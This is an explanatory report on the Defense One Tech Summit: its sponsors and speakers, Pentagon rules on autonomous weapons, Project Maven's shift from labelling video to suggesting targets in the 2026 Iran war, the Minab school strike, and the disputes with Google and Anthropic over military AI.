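# The Defense One Tech Summit and what its speakers have said about military AI and autonomy

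## Who runs the Defense One Tech Summit, who pays for it and who speaks there?

The Defense One Tech Summit is a conference on military technology in the Washington area. The trade publication Defense One has held it every year since 2016, usually in June. The speakers include military officers, intelligence officials, company executives and officials from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). They talk about artificial intelligence, drones, missiles, space and military purchasing. Journalists lead most of the interviews and panels. Companies that sell to the Pentagon can also pay for time on the same stage.

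Atlantic Media, then the publisher of *The Atlantic*, launched Defense One in 2013 as an online-only offshoot of *Government Executive*, its magazine for federal managers. An early profile, Digiday's *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*, described eight full-time editorial staff and a business that relied heavily on events. Advertisers included AT&T, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Northrop Grumman. In 2020 the *Government Executive* group, now called GovExec, passed from Atlantic Media to a private equity firm, Growth Catalyst Partners. About a year later, Perlberg's *Government Executive built a profitable media company* reported that GovExec expected more than $30 million in revenue that year, with a profit margin above 20% by its chairman's account. Those figures cover the whole company, of which the summit is a small part.

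Kevin Baron, Defense One's founding editor, said in GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023) that its live events "serve one purpose: journalism." On the same page, GovExec offered companies "brand elevation" in front of defense audiences. The summit's program can serve both purposes, and the difference matters to anyone reading it as a record of what the military thinks about AI.

### Eleven summits

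The first summit took place on June 10, 2016 at the Newseum, a museum of journalism in Washington. Its main guest was Ash Carter, the defense secretary, who was then courting Silicon Valley. In its invitation, Defense One explained the reason for the event by saying that after the Second World War the government had paid for two thirds of American research and the private sector for one third, and that the shares had since flipped. The second summit, on July 13, 2017, was also at the Newseum, according to The American Legion's *Defense One holds second annual technology summit* (2017). Programs survive for the third and fourth summits, in 2018 and 2019, but neither gives a date.

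Defense One originally planned the 2020 summit for a single day, June 18, with a hands-on exhibition called the D Lab, according to Satellite Today's *Defense One Tech Summit* (2020). During the pandemic, it became a three-day online event, held June 16 to 18. An invitation from the software company ServiceNow (2020) features Preston Dunlap, the Air Force's chief architect, but no full program for that year has turned up.

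The 2021 and 2022 summits were also online, each spread over five afternoons. GovExec announced both in press releases, the first titled *Top Military, Government, Cybersecurity, Technology, and Intelligence Leaders Discuss the Future*. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, was the headline guest both times. In 2023 the summit was partly in person again, with an online afternoon on June 14 and a full day at the Ronald Reagan Building in Washington on June 15, according to GovExec's release for that year. The 2024 summit was held in person on June 18.

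Defense One (2025) billed the June 26, 2025 summit as the tenth and offered an online version. That summit and the next, on June 16, 2026, were at the Ritz-Carlton in Pentagon City, Arlington. GovEvents' *Defense One Tech Summit 2026* (2026) lists admission as free for government and military staff and $295 for contractors. Defense One puts attendance at more than 300.

### What a sponsor buys

Defense One calls its sponsors underwriters. The most prominent package in GovExec's *Defense One Tech Summit*, a sales page for the tenth summit, is the Elite Underwriter. It gives a company 15 minutes on stage for an interview, talk or panel with its own experts and "content," plus the full registration list for "targeted outreach" afterwards. Other options look cheaper, though the page lists no prices. They include a few minutes of remarks at lunch or the closing reception, and a private breakfast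 where two or three company experts sit with about ten Pentagon officials and practitioners, followed by a branded white paper. Free tickets for officials make commercial sense, since officials' names are a large part of what sponsors pay for.

The number of sponsored sessions has grown. There was one in 2016, from Dell, and two in 2018, from IBM and Lockheed Martin. Defense One marked five sessions as sponsored on its 2024 agenda. On the 2026 agenda, it marked six of the 16 sessions, from SAP, Maximus, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and OpenText.

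Google's two sessions on Defense One's 2025 agenda show how the two kinds differ. In one, Leigh Palmer, a Google vice president, was due to join executives from OpenAI, Oracle and Gecko Robotics on a panel moderated by Lauren Williams, a senior editor at Defense One. The advertised questions included what was holding back adoption and how to deploy AI in a "secure, ethical" way. In the other, which was "sponsored by Google," Ahmed Ali, who manages Google's defense accounts, was to share best practices and success stories. The host was Constance Sayers, GovExec's president. Google's cloud business was among the summit's sponsors by 2021. In 2018, after staff protests, the company had decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to find objects in drone video.

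The 2026 summit followed the same pattern. Kevin Mulligan of Google was scheduled to explain how defense agencies could use Gemini for Government, a version of Google's AI model, on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The host was Aaron Heffron, GovExec's president of insights and research. On the panel, an editor chose the questions and competitors could respond to each other, while in the sponsored session the sponsor supplied the topic and the host was an executive of GovExec, which the sponsor was paying. A vendor's pitch is decent evidence of what the vendor wants to sell, but poor evidence of whether the product works or what its risks are.

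The distinction is sometimes less clear than this. Defense One's *tech summit 2019* (2019) lists a member of Lockheed Martin's communications staff as moderator of the company's own session on autonomous drone racing. The journalists who moderated panels in 2018 and 2019 included reporters from MSNBC, CBS News, *Foreign Policy* and Ars Technica, but in 2025 and 2026 they all worked for GovExec or Defense One.

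### Agendas and what happened on the day

The summit's agendas don't confirm who spoke, because its plans change. One 2025 agenda lists the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, as the morning keynote speaker. Another lists her deputy, Leslie Beavers, at 1 p.m. Defense One later included Beavers, but not Arrington, in its list of past speakers, so Beavers probably gave the talk. GovEvents' *Defense One Tech Summit* advertised Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's top acquisition official, for the 2019 summit, but the program doesn't list her.

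Summaries published after the summit can be no more reliable than the advance publicity. After the 2026 event, Defense One (2026) wrote that the discussions had covered "autocratic approaches to AI," a topic from the advance publicity, but no session on the agenda was devoted to it. The summary is the same publicity put into the past tense, with one verb only half changed ("will highlighted"). Only a transcript, a recording or a news report can establish what someone said at the summit.

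### Who gets billed

Agendas are good evidence of whom the organizer wanted on stage. The count below covers everyone billed to speak in the five years for which a full program was available, grouped by the type of employer listed at the time. It includes people who spoke in sponsored sessions or gave sponsors' remarks at meals. It excludes moderators, hosts and GovExec's own staff, including an analyst from Forecast International, a GovExec company. Congress and NATO count as government, investors and consultants as companies, and nonprofit research organizations as institutes.

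| Year | Government or military | Company | Research institute or university | Advocacy group | Company speakers outside sponsors' slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2024 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 6 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 2026 | 9 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

One person in 2018, Robert Work, fits no column because that year's program billed him only as a former deputy defense secretary. The last column also counts a 2025 talk by an HP executive, who appeared alone and without a moderator, as a sponsor's slot.

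Government speakers outnumbered company speakers by more than five to one in 2018. By 2025 companies had a majority of about 70%, and that majority shrank somewhat in 2026. Sponsored sessions explain only part of the change, because companies also outnumbered government on the journalists' own panels in both years. The shift was sudden. As recently as 2024, only one company speaker had an unsponsored place. The numbers are small enough that a few cancellations could change these proportions.

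Some of the 2026 panel descriptions read as if the organizer had hoped for more officials. One panel was to examine how the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office works with industry, but nobody from that office was on it. Another was billed as featuring the "architects" of the nation's orbital shield, but its panelists were two executives, one from the satellite company Vantor and one from the radar company LeoLabs.

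A speaker's employer is also only a rough guide to their outlook, because some speakers have moved between sectors. Defense One's 2026 speakers page lists Veronica Daigle of the investment firm Red Cell Partners, a former assistant secretary of defense, and Brandon Tseng of the drone maker Shield AI, a former Navy SEAL. It also lists Kedar Pavgi of the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that buys and adapts commercial technology), who once reported for Defense One.

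No speaker in any of the five years came from an advocacy group, including the groups that campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person). The closest to a critic was Heather Roff, a University of Cambridge researcher who had written about the need for meaningful human control of such weapons. Her 2018 panel was about what the Pentagon could learn from Silicon Valley. The description of the 2025 opening panel included ethics, accountability and international law, and its four speakers came from two defense companies, the Defense Innovation Unit and a military intelligence agency. Moderators could still ask critical questions, and officials sometimes raise doubts of their own.

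### The rules behind the speeches

When a Pentagon official at the summit promises that a human will stay in control, the promise is based on written policy, mainly Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person does not have to approve each attack. The directive allows autonomous weapons, but most new ones need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defenses of bases and ships against sudden or massed attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

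In February 2020 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, added five ethical principles for all military AI, on the advice of an outside panel, the Defense Innovation Board. AI was to be responsible (people remain answerable for its use), equitable (the Pentagon takes steps to reduce unintended bias), traceable (staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data), reliable (it has defined uses and passes tests for them) and governable. The last principle bears most directly on human control. It calls for the ability to detect unintended behavior and to disengage or switch off a system that shows it. The directive has included the principles since its 2023 revision.

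The current AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, has a different emphasis and aims for an "AI-first" force. In it, Hegseth set up a series of fast-moving projects, told the department to field new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) within 30 days of their public release, and called for contracts that allow "any lawful use." Its passage on responsible AI is mostly about keeping out ideological bias and company restrictions that go beyond the law. In June, President Trump ordered the military and the national security agencies to speed up adoption further (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

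The directive was still in place at least half a year after the new strategy came out. In July 2026, Tan (2026) still treated the directive's definitions as the Pentagon's own in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and argued for updating them at a time when there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The status of the five principles is less certain. They remain in place to the extent that the 2023 text does, but the strategy gives them little weight.

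Who is in charge of the weapons has clearly changed. Hegseth issued a memo creating a single manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, came on September 30 (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, the officials working on it were still setting deadlines to firm it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is unclear how the directive's two reviews will fit with a command built to use autonomous weapons.

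## What did officials say in 2016 and 2017 about human control of military AI?

At the first summit, in June 2016, a Pentagon official warned that machines could one day fight faster than people could follow. At the second, in July 2017, the officer in charge of Project Maven said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon." Within nine years, Maven was suggesting targets in a war with Iran.

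### Roper's warning about speed

The warning came from William Roper, who ran the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon office that finds new uses for the military's existing weapons. He spoke alongside Steven Walker, deputy director of DARPA, the Pentagon's long-range research agency. The fullest account is *At DoD, Building Autonomy into the World of War*, by Pellerin, a writer for the Pentagon's own news service.

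Roper began by saying that companies were developing networks, data analysis and machine learning without any military request, and that any country with enough money could adapt them as well as the United States could. Together, these tools would let a computer take in and interpret huge amounts of data. Roper said the "scary" part was that such a system could process information and react ever faster, until people could no longer keep up. A rival might then link the analysis to "automatic cyber tools or other things that take a response," all in less than a second. A whole level of conflict would then take place "before people even understand what's happening."

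Roper said only that this "may not be a path that the U.S. wants to go down." Breaking Defense's *Robots, Techies, & Troops* gives a second, firmer account, in which the United States will insist on human control of lethal weapons even if that slows its response. But that wording is the reporter's paraphrase, and it turns a preference into something closer to a commitment.

The same reporter, Sydney J. Freedberg Jr., compared the danger to the 1987 stock market crash, which Freedberg blamed on unexpected interactions between Wall Street firms' electronic trading systems. Neither article quotes Roper making that comparison. Roper was talking about a rival that deliberately automates its responses, whereas Freedberg's comparison involves automated systems triggering each other without anyone intending it.

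Roper's argument is most convincing for cyber operations, where an attack and the response can both happen within a second. Ships and missiles take longer to arrive, so people have more time to think, though not always enough. Roper did not give a date or name a country that was building such a system.

Roper's answer was that people would learn to "quarterback" teams of autonomous machines instead of each operating one directly. This would take a new level of training, and Roper thought experienced American operators would be an advantage. Quarterbacking lets fewer people control more machines, but it does not solve the problem of sub-second fighting, because a person directing ten machines reacts no faster than a person directing one.

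In March 2017, Roper told an Air Force Association audience that a war of truly autonomous robots, acting and killing by themselves, "is a future I just can't see," Breaking Defense (2017) reported. That is easy to reconcile with the earlier warning if machine-speed conflict stays in computer networks, but the "other things" in Roper's 2016 remarks suggest that it might not stay there.

### Walker on explainable AI

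Walker also said that people did not understand the machines they were supposed to control. He said of machine learning and deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on examples) that "we don't fully understand today how they work." DARPA had just approved a program in "explainable AI," which would show an operator more about how a system had reached its answer.

The research ran from 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), an update by the program's manager at DARPA, lists the questions a user should be able to answer, including when the system fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain. The program produced software tools and ran experiments with users, but it did not produce a general method for explaining what a deep learning system does.

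Walker's program could not have solved Roper's problem, because even a good explanation takes too long to read during an exchange that lasts less than a second. An explanation can still help an officer decide beforehand when to rely on a system, or find out afterwards what went wrong.

The problem Walker described has since become more pressing because the military now uses language models that write fluent advice. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that operators may defer too readily to a model that presents ranked targets with precise coordinates. They write that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise argues that human analysts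 must know when to question a machine's recommendation, an ability DARPA had set out to give users a decade earlier.

### Carter's speech

Ash Carter, the defense secretary, spoke later the same day about getting technology faster. He said that the technology base is now commercial and global, and that leadership depends on "who can out-innovate faster than anyone else," according to the Pentagon's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Carter at the Defense One Tech Summit*. As an example of slow buying, he cited the MRAP, a truck built to survive roadside bombs, which the Pentagon had to buy outside its normal system to get it to troops in time. He also named three new members of the Defense Innovation Board: Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, the retired admiral William McRaven and the writer Walter Isaacson.

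In the speech, Carter listed autonomy among several research fields. He promised small drones that a fighter jet could release at nine tenths of the speed of sound, but set no limits on what AI weapons might do. Reporters at the session asked about China, hacking the Islamic State and who would join the board. The board later considered the ethics of military AI, and its advice led to the five principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

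### Cukor's plan for Project Maven

Project Maven was meant to relieve analysts who had millions of hours of video to review. In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team under Marine Colonel Drew Cukor to apply machine learning to the video. That July, Cukor told the summit that algorithms would be running on government systems by the end of the year, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

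Maven relied on computer vision, in which engineers train a neural network on labeled pictures until it can find the same kinds of objects in new pictures. Cukor's team was starting with 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State.

Cukor described the algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger package of software and hardware. Government analysts and engineers first had to sort and clean the data, and a commercial firm would provide services for labeling it on classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon was also buying graphics processors to train the algorithms, and was about to hold a competition among companies to write them. The software would then need an interface for the analysts, integration with existing equipment and continual adjustment once it was in use. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," said Cukor, who allowed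 about 36 months for the whole process.

Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or even three times as much work. The Pentagon's account includes no goal for accuracy, such as a limit on missed objects or false alarms, even though an analyst who covers three times as much video has to trust the software to point to the right part of it.

Cukor's assurance about weapons was that "AI will not be selecting a target [in combat] … any time soon." The bracketed words are the Pentagon writer's. Cukor said AI would complement the human operator and that many tasks weren't ready for it. His assurance was a forecast about the technology. He gave no date and didn't promise a rule. He also left open what "selecting" meant. If the software picks a vehicle out of a video and an officer then decides to attack it, both have done some of the selecting.

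### From finding objects to suggesting targets

Cukor's team met the deadline. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that Maven's algorithms reached US forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google left the program in 2018, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took its place.

The ambiguity in "selecting" had practical consequences in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm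 and never released the results of a second review.

A person ordered that attack, which came well within Cukor's 36 months, so his forecast was still literally true. But the commander might never have known about the vehicle without Maven.

Shabibi also found in the wider record that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, and found no evidence from Somalia that the software had reduced it. Which strikes used Maven remains classified, so the comparison can't separate the software's effect from changes in the number of strikes or the rules for them. The increase is a reason to doubt that AI made targeting more careful, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the additional deaths.

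Maven has since grown far beyond video. Its main product today is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports. Officers can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The system can suggest targets, help rank them and calculate the fuel and munitions needed to hit them. It also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to search and summarize documents.

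The Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

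Maven's biggest test has been the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets on the first day, and that the total reached 13,000 strikes after 38 days.

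A thousand targets in a day is one about every 90 seconds. That average overstates the haste, because Central Command keeps a list of Iranian targets compiled over decades, and analysts had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before. Even so, software that generates and ranks targets does a good part of the selecting, whoever approves the result, so the period covered by Cukor's "any time soon" has ended.

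Roper's warning has held up in part. Speed did put pressure on human judgment, but the United States set the pace, and its commanders treated this as an advantage. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." Accounts of the war describe people approving strikes with the help of software, which is still far from machines responding to each other in fractions of a second.

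Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check whether a proposed target was legitimate, and that mistakes would follow. He also thought leaders had confused speed and scale with winning. Axios reported that by July, Cooper was telling Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November.

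### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while some earlier reports put it at 175 or more. Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had indicated that the United States was responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error was probably the cause. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

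AI's role in the bombing is in dispute. In March, Albergotti cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the compound was a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite images, and that the analysts had failed to notice new walls and a separate entrance, or to record public information that a school was there. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and software that compared old and new images might have caught the mistake. Much of this account describes how the military normally works, and Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison in this case.

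Later reports attribute a larger role to AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting, old intelligence and old satellite images had all contributed. O'Connor cites press reports in which US officials also mentioned ignored warnings. The technology site The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that the military had missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Some targeting experts concluded that the military needed more automation, such as a check against Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review.

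Both accounts could be right. Analysts may have left an outdated entry in a database, and officers working at Maven's pace may then have approved it without rechecking it. In that case, the original error was human, and the software left less time to find it. Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that people might come to depend too much on the software's output and cut their own checks short.

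Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and did not know what part Claude had played in it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He said the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. That may be true of the procedure, but it doesn't show what the person who approved this strike had seen or how long they had to look at it.

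In a March letter quoted by Common Dreams, House Democrats had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that no one would check the results afterwards, and that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians. As of November 26, 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab.

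## Should AI companies work for the military, and how has the summit argued it?

Robert Work spoke at the third summit on June 26, 2018, just after Google had decided to leave Project Maven, which he had started as deputy defense secretary. Work said the employees who had pushed Google to leave had "created an enormous moral hazard for themselves." Eight years later, the Pentagon was in court with another AI company, Anthropic, which wanted to keep working for the military but refused to allow two uses of its model.

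### Why Google's employees objected

In April 2018 about 3,100 Google employees, and later more than 4,000, signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked Google to cancel Maven and to adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology," according to South Asia Citizens Wire's *Our employer shouldn’t be in the business of war* (2018). They warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They also argued that Google "cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," so it would share the responsibility if the Pentagon used the software to kill someone.

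Google's managers gave way in stages. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff in April that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, Fortune (2018) reported. On June 1, Greene announced that Google would not renew the Maven contract, which ran into 2019. The principles, published less than a week later, ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work, which Google was still seeking. In May, its representatives had handed out pitch sheets at a special operations trade conference.

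### Work's reply

Work appeared at the summit with the chief executive of Govini, a data company whose advisory board he had recently joined. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, published the fullest quotations. Work accepted that Maven "might end up with us taking a shot," but said it might also save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians from an attack. Economists use "moral hazard" to mean taking risks because others will bear the cost. In Work's version, Google's employees avoided a part in any killing but left someone else in danger.

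Work used the 500 as an illustration and gave no estimate. In Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018), he said that three seven-person teams working constantly could look through only about 15% of the drone video. An algorithm that scanned the rest might detect an attack being prepared. Whether the software saves lives overall depends on how accurate it is and what commanders do with its findings. The later Airwars investigation found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

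Work's argument also did not address the employees' moral reason. They had not said that Maven would take more lives than it saved, and a person can believe that a weapon saves lives on balance and still refuse to build it. Work was right that refusing can also cause harm, but how much depends on whether someone else can do the job. More than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over Google's work, according to an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, and Palantir eventually did. The employees therefore got Google out of Maven but did not stop the project. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told the Center that without the best engineers the military would end up with "a far less capable product," whose mistakes could put troops in danger.

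Work's second argument was that people would review Maven's output before anyone used it in a strike. According to C4ISRNET, a military technology publication, he called the employees' reasoning "a bank shot" because the harm they feared was so indirect. He also said the Pentagon had deliberately chosen the "least objectionable" use of AI. This was a fair description of Maven in 2018, when the software only labeled objects.

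But Work also called Maven a "pathfinder," meant to show officers what AI could do, and the employees had reason to worry about what would follow it. *How the Pentagon Is Trying to Shame Google and Googlers* (2018), a blog post from the same day, argued that work that looks defensive often "morphs into attack systems." Maven's later role in suggesting targets in Iran supports that argument, although people still approved the strikes.

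Work's third argument was about China, where Google had opened an AI center in 2017. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion," its armed forces draw on civilian research, so anything from the center would "ultimately end up in the hands of the Chinese military," Work said. He added that he had not seen any Google employees object. If this accusation of inconsistency was fair, it gave the employees a reason to protest against the Chinese center as well, rather than to accept Maven. Work's claim about "anything" from the center is also sweeping, and the press reports of his speech include no example of research that had reached the Chinese military.

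By mid-August the employees had spoken up about China, challenging their company over a censored search engine it was building for the Chinese market. Rushkoff (2018) noted this with approval in *Dear Google Employees*. Their complaint was about censorship, so it answers only part of Work's charge.

Work said he was "alarmed" by Google's withdrawal and hoped other companies would not follow. General James Holmes, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, shared that worry but was more relaxed about the protest. He told journalists two days later that dissent "is part of being an American," according to Axios' *Military needs AI help from companies like Google*.

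### The Silicon Valley panel

Four speakers responded to Work later that day, on a panel about what the Pentagon could learn from Silicon Valley. Two of them were unconvinced by his main argument, which was about saving lives. Heather Roff, the Cambridge ethics researcher, said that counting lives saved "starts to obfuscate second, third, and fourth-order effects." She added that the big technology companies are multinational, so helping the American defense industry might help other countries too. Christy Monaco, a serving intelligence official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, asked, "How many lives do you save if you avoid an action?"

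A third panelist, the Defense Innovation Board's executive director, Josh Marcuse, took a position closer to Work's. He said adversaries would use AI and he didn't want to "show up with a dumb weapon on a smart battlefield." But he also called AI "really, really dangerous" and said the Pentagon wanted the companies' help to use it safely. He said the engineers who objected should be "active participants" in making sure ethics and safety came first, according to Trajectory Magazine's *The DoD-Silicon Valley Culture Divide*. This was a serious offer to engineers worried about careless use of AI, but it offered little to those who did not want to build military technology at all.

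Marcuse also urged the Pentagon to decide faster and take more risks with prototypes, and Monaco told the audience to "fail forward." Trial and error is a normal way to improve software, but it is much less suitable for finding out whether a targeting system confuses farm trucks with military ones. The published accounts do not explain how Marcuse would have decided which risks were acceptable.

Captain Sean Heritage, acting head of DIUx, played down the revolt as the work of a few people. He said Silicon Valley was more willing to help than it had been in the aftermath of Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance. The reports include nothing from him on ethics or safety. Nobody on the panel worked for a technology company, so neither Google nor its employees were represented.

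### How the dispute led to the 2020 principles

The Pentagon was more worried than Heritage sounded. Two days after the summit, about 50 defense officials received an internal memo that read, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," according to the Center for Public Integrity. The department set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, with disaster relief as its first major project, and asked the Defense Innovation Board to review the ethics of military AI.

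Marcuse managed the review, and Eric Schmidt, former executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired the board. The board was to hold public meetings with AI experts over about nine months. Marcuse said it was looking for critics, whose concerns he called "really valid and legitimate." A large part of the purpose was to recruit experts. Marcuse said China could conscript its experts but American ones "have to choose to work with us," so the Pentagon had to offer them a "meaningful, verifiable commitment." Klare's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use* also traced the project to the Google protest.

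The board's recommendations became the basis of the five principles of 2020, which do not ban any type of weapon. Marcuse had said early on that he did not expect the board to try to change the existing policy on autonomous weapons. The commitment was meaningful, but the principles give an engineer at Google no way to check whether the military follows them. It was also easy to downgrade, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did with the AI strategy of January 2026.

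Later in 2018, Google declined to compete for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*. Its pledge not to develop AI for weapons outlasted the Maven contract, but the company removed it in February 2025, Fortune (2026) reported.

### OpenAI, Google and Oracle in 2025

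Four months later, Google, Oracle and OpenAI were due to share a panel at the summit. Defense One listed Katrina Mulligan, head of national security at OpenAI for Government, as OpenAI's speaker. The panel description included the question of what was at stake "if the U.S. loses its AI edge," but left out the 2018 question of whether such companies should work for the military at all.

Their terms were still open to argument, and by the fall the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about them.

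### Anthropic's two restrictions

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare." These facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

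During talks that fall about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company was also concerned that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not been written to address.

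Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement," according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The department objected to a supplier having a say, and Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would ever hold "any veto power" over it.

Even if the Pentagon wanted neither use, the two sides still had something to dispute. Parnell was describing an intention, which the department could change on its own, while a change to the contract would need Anthropic's consent. "Lawful" also covers a lot, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each attack. Work had offered human review as a reassurance in 2018, and Anthropic wanted something similar in the contract.

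The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry. "Lethal autonomous warfare" is a vague phrase, and an officer defending a ship against a missile attack should not have to wonder whether a supplier's terms cover the situation. A precise definition might have solved the problem, and the two sides exchanged draft wording for three months.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose the military to sabotage or spying. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, while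 Claude was still running inside Maven.

Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. When Google left in 2018, officials tried to win Silicon Valley back. This time Anthropic wanted to stay, and the government tried to cut it off from the rest of the defense industry as well as the Pentagon.

### The 2026 summit

The 2026 summit took place during this dispute. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon in February, according to Quartz (2026). Eight days before the summit, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

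On June 16, Defense One listed Mohammed Husain, who works on cyber projects at OpenAI, as a speaker on a panel with Kathryn Harris of the data company Scale AI, an executive from the contractor Peraton and Mark Nehmer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The panel description's premise was that the Pentagon was putting generative models into "every facet of the kill chain," the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It named computing power, data and the use of frontier models in command and control as topics. It did not mention ethics, which the 2025 description had, or any limits on what the models might do.

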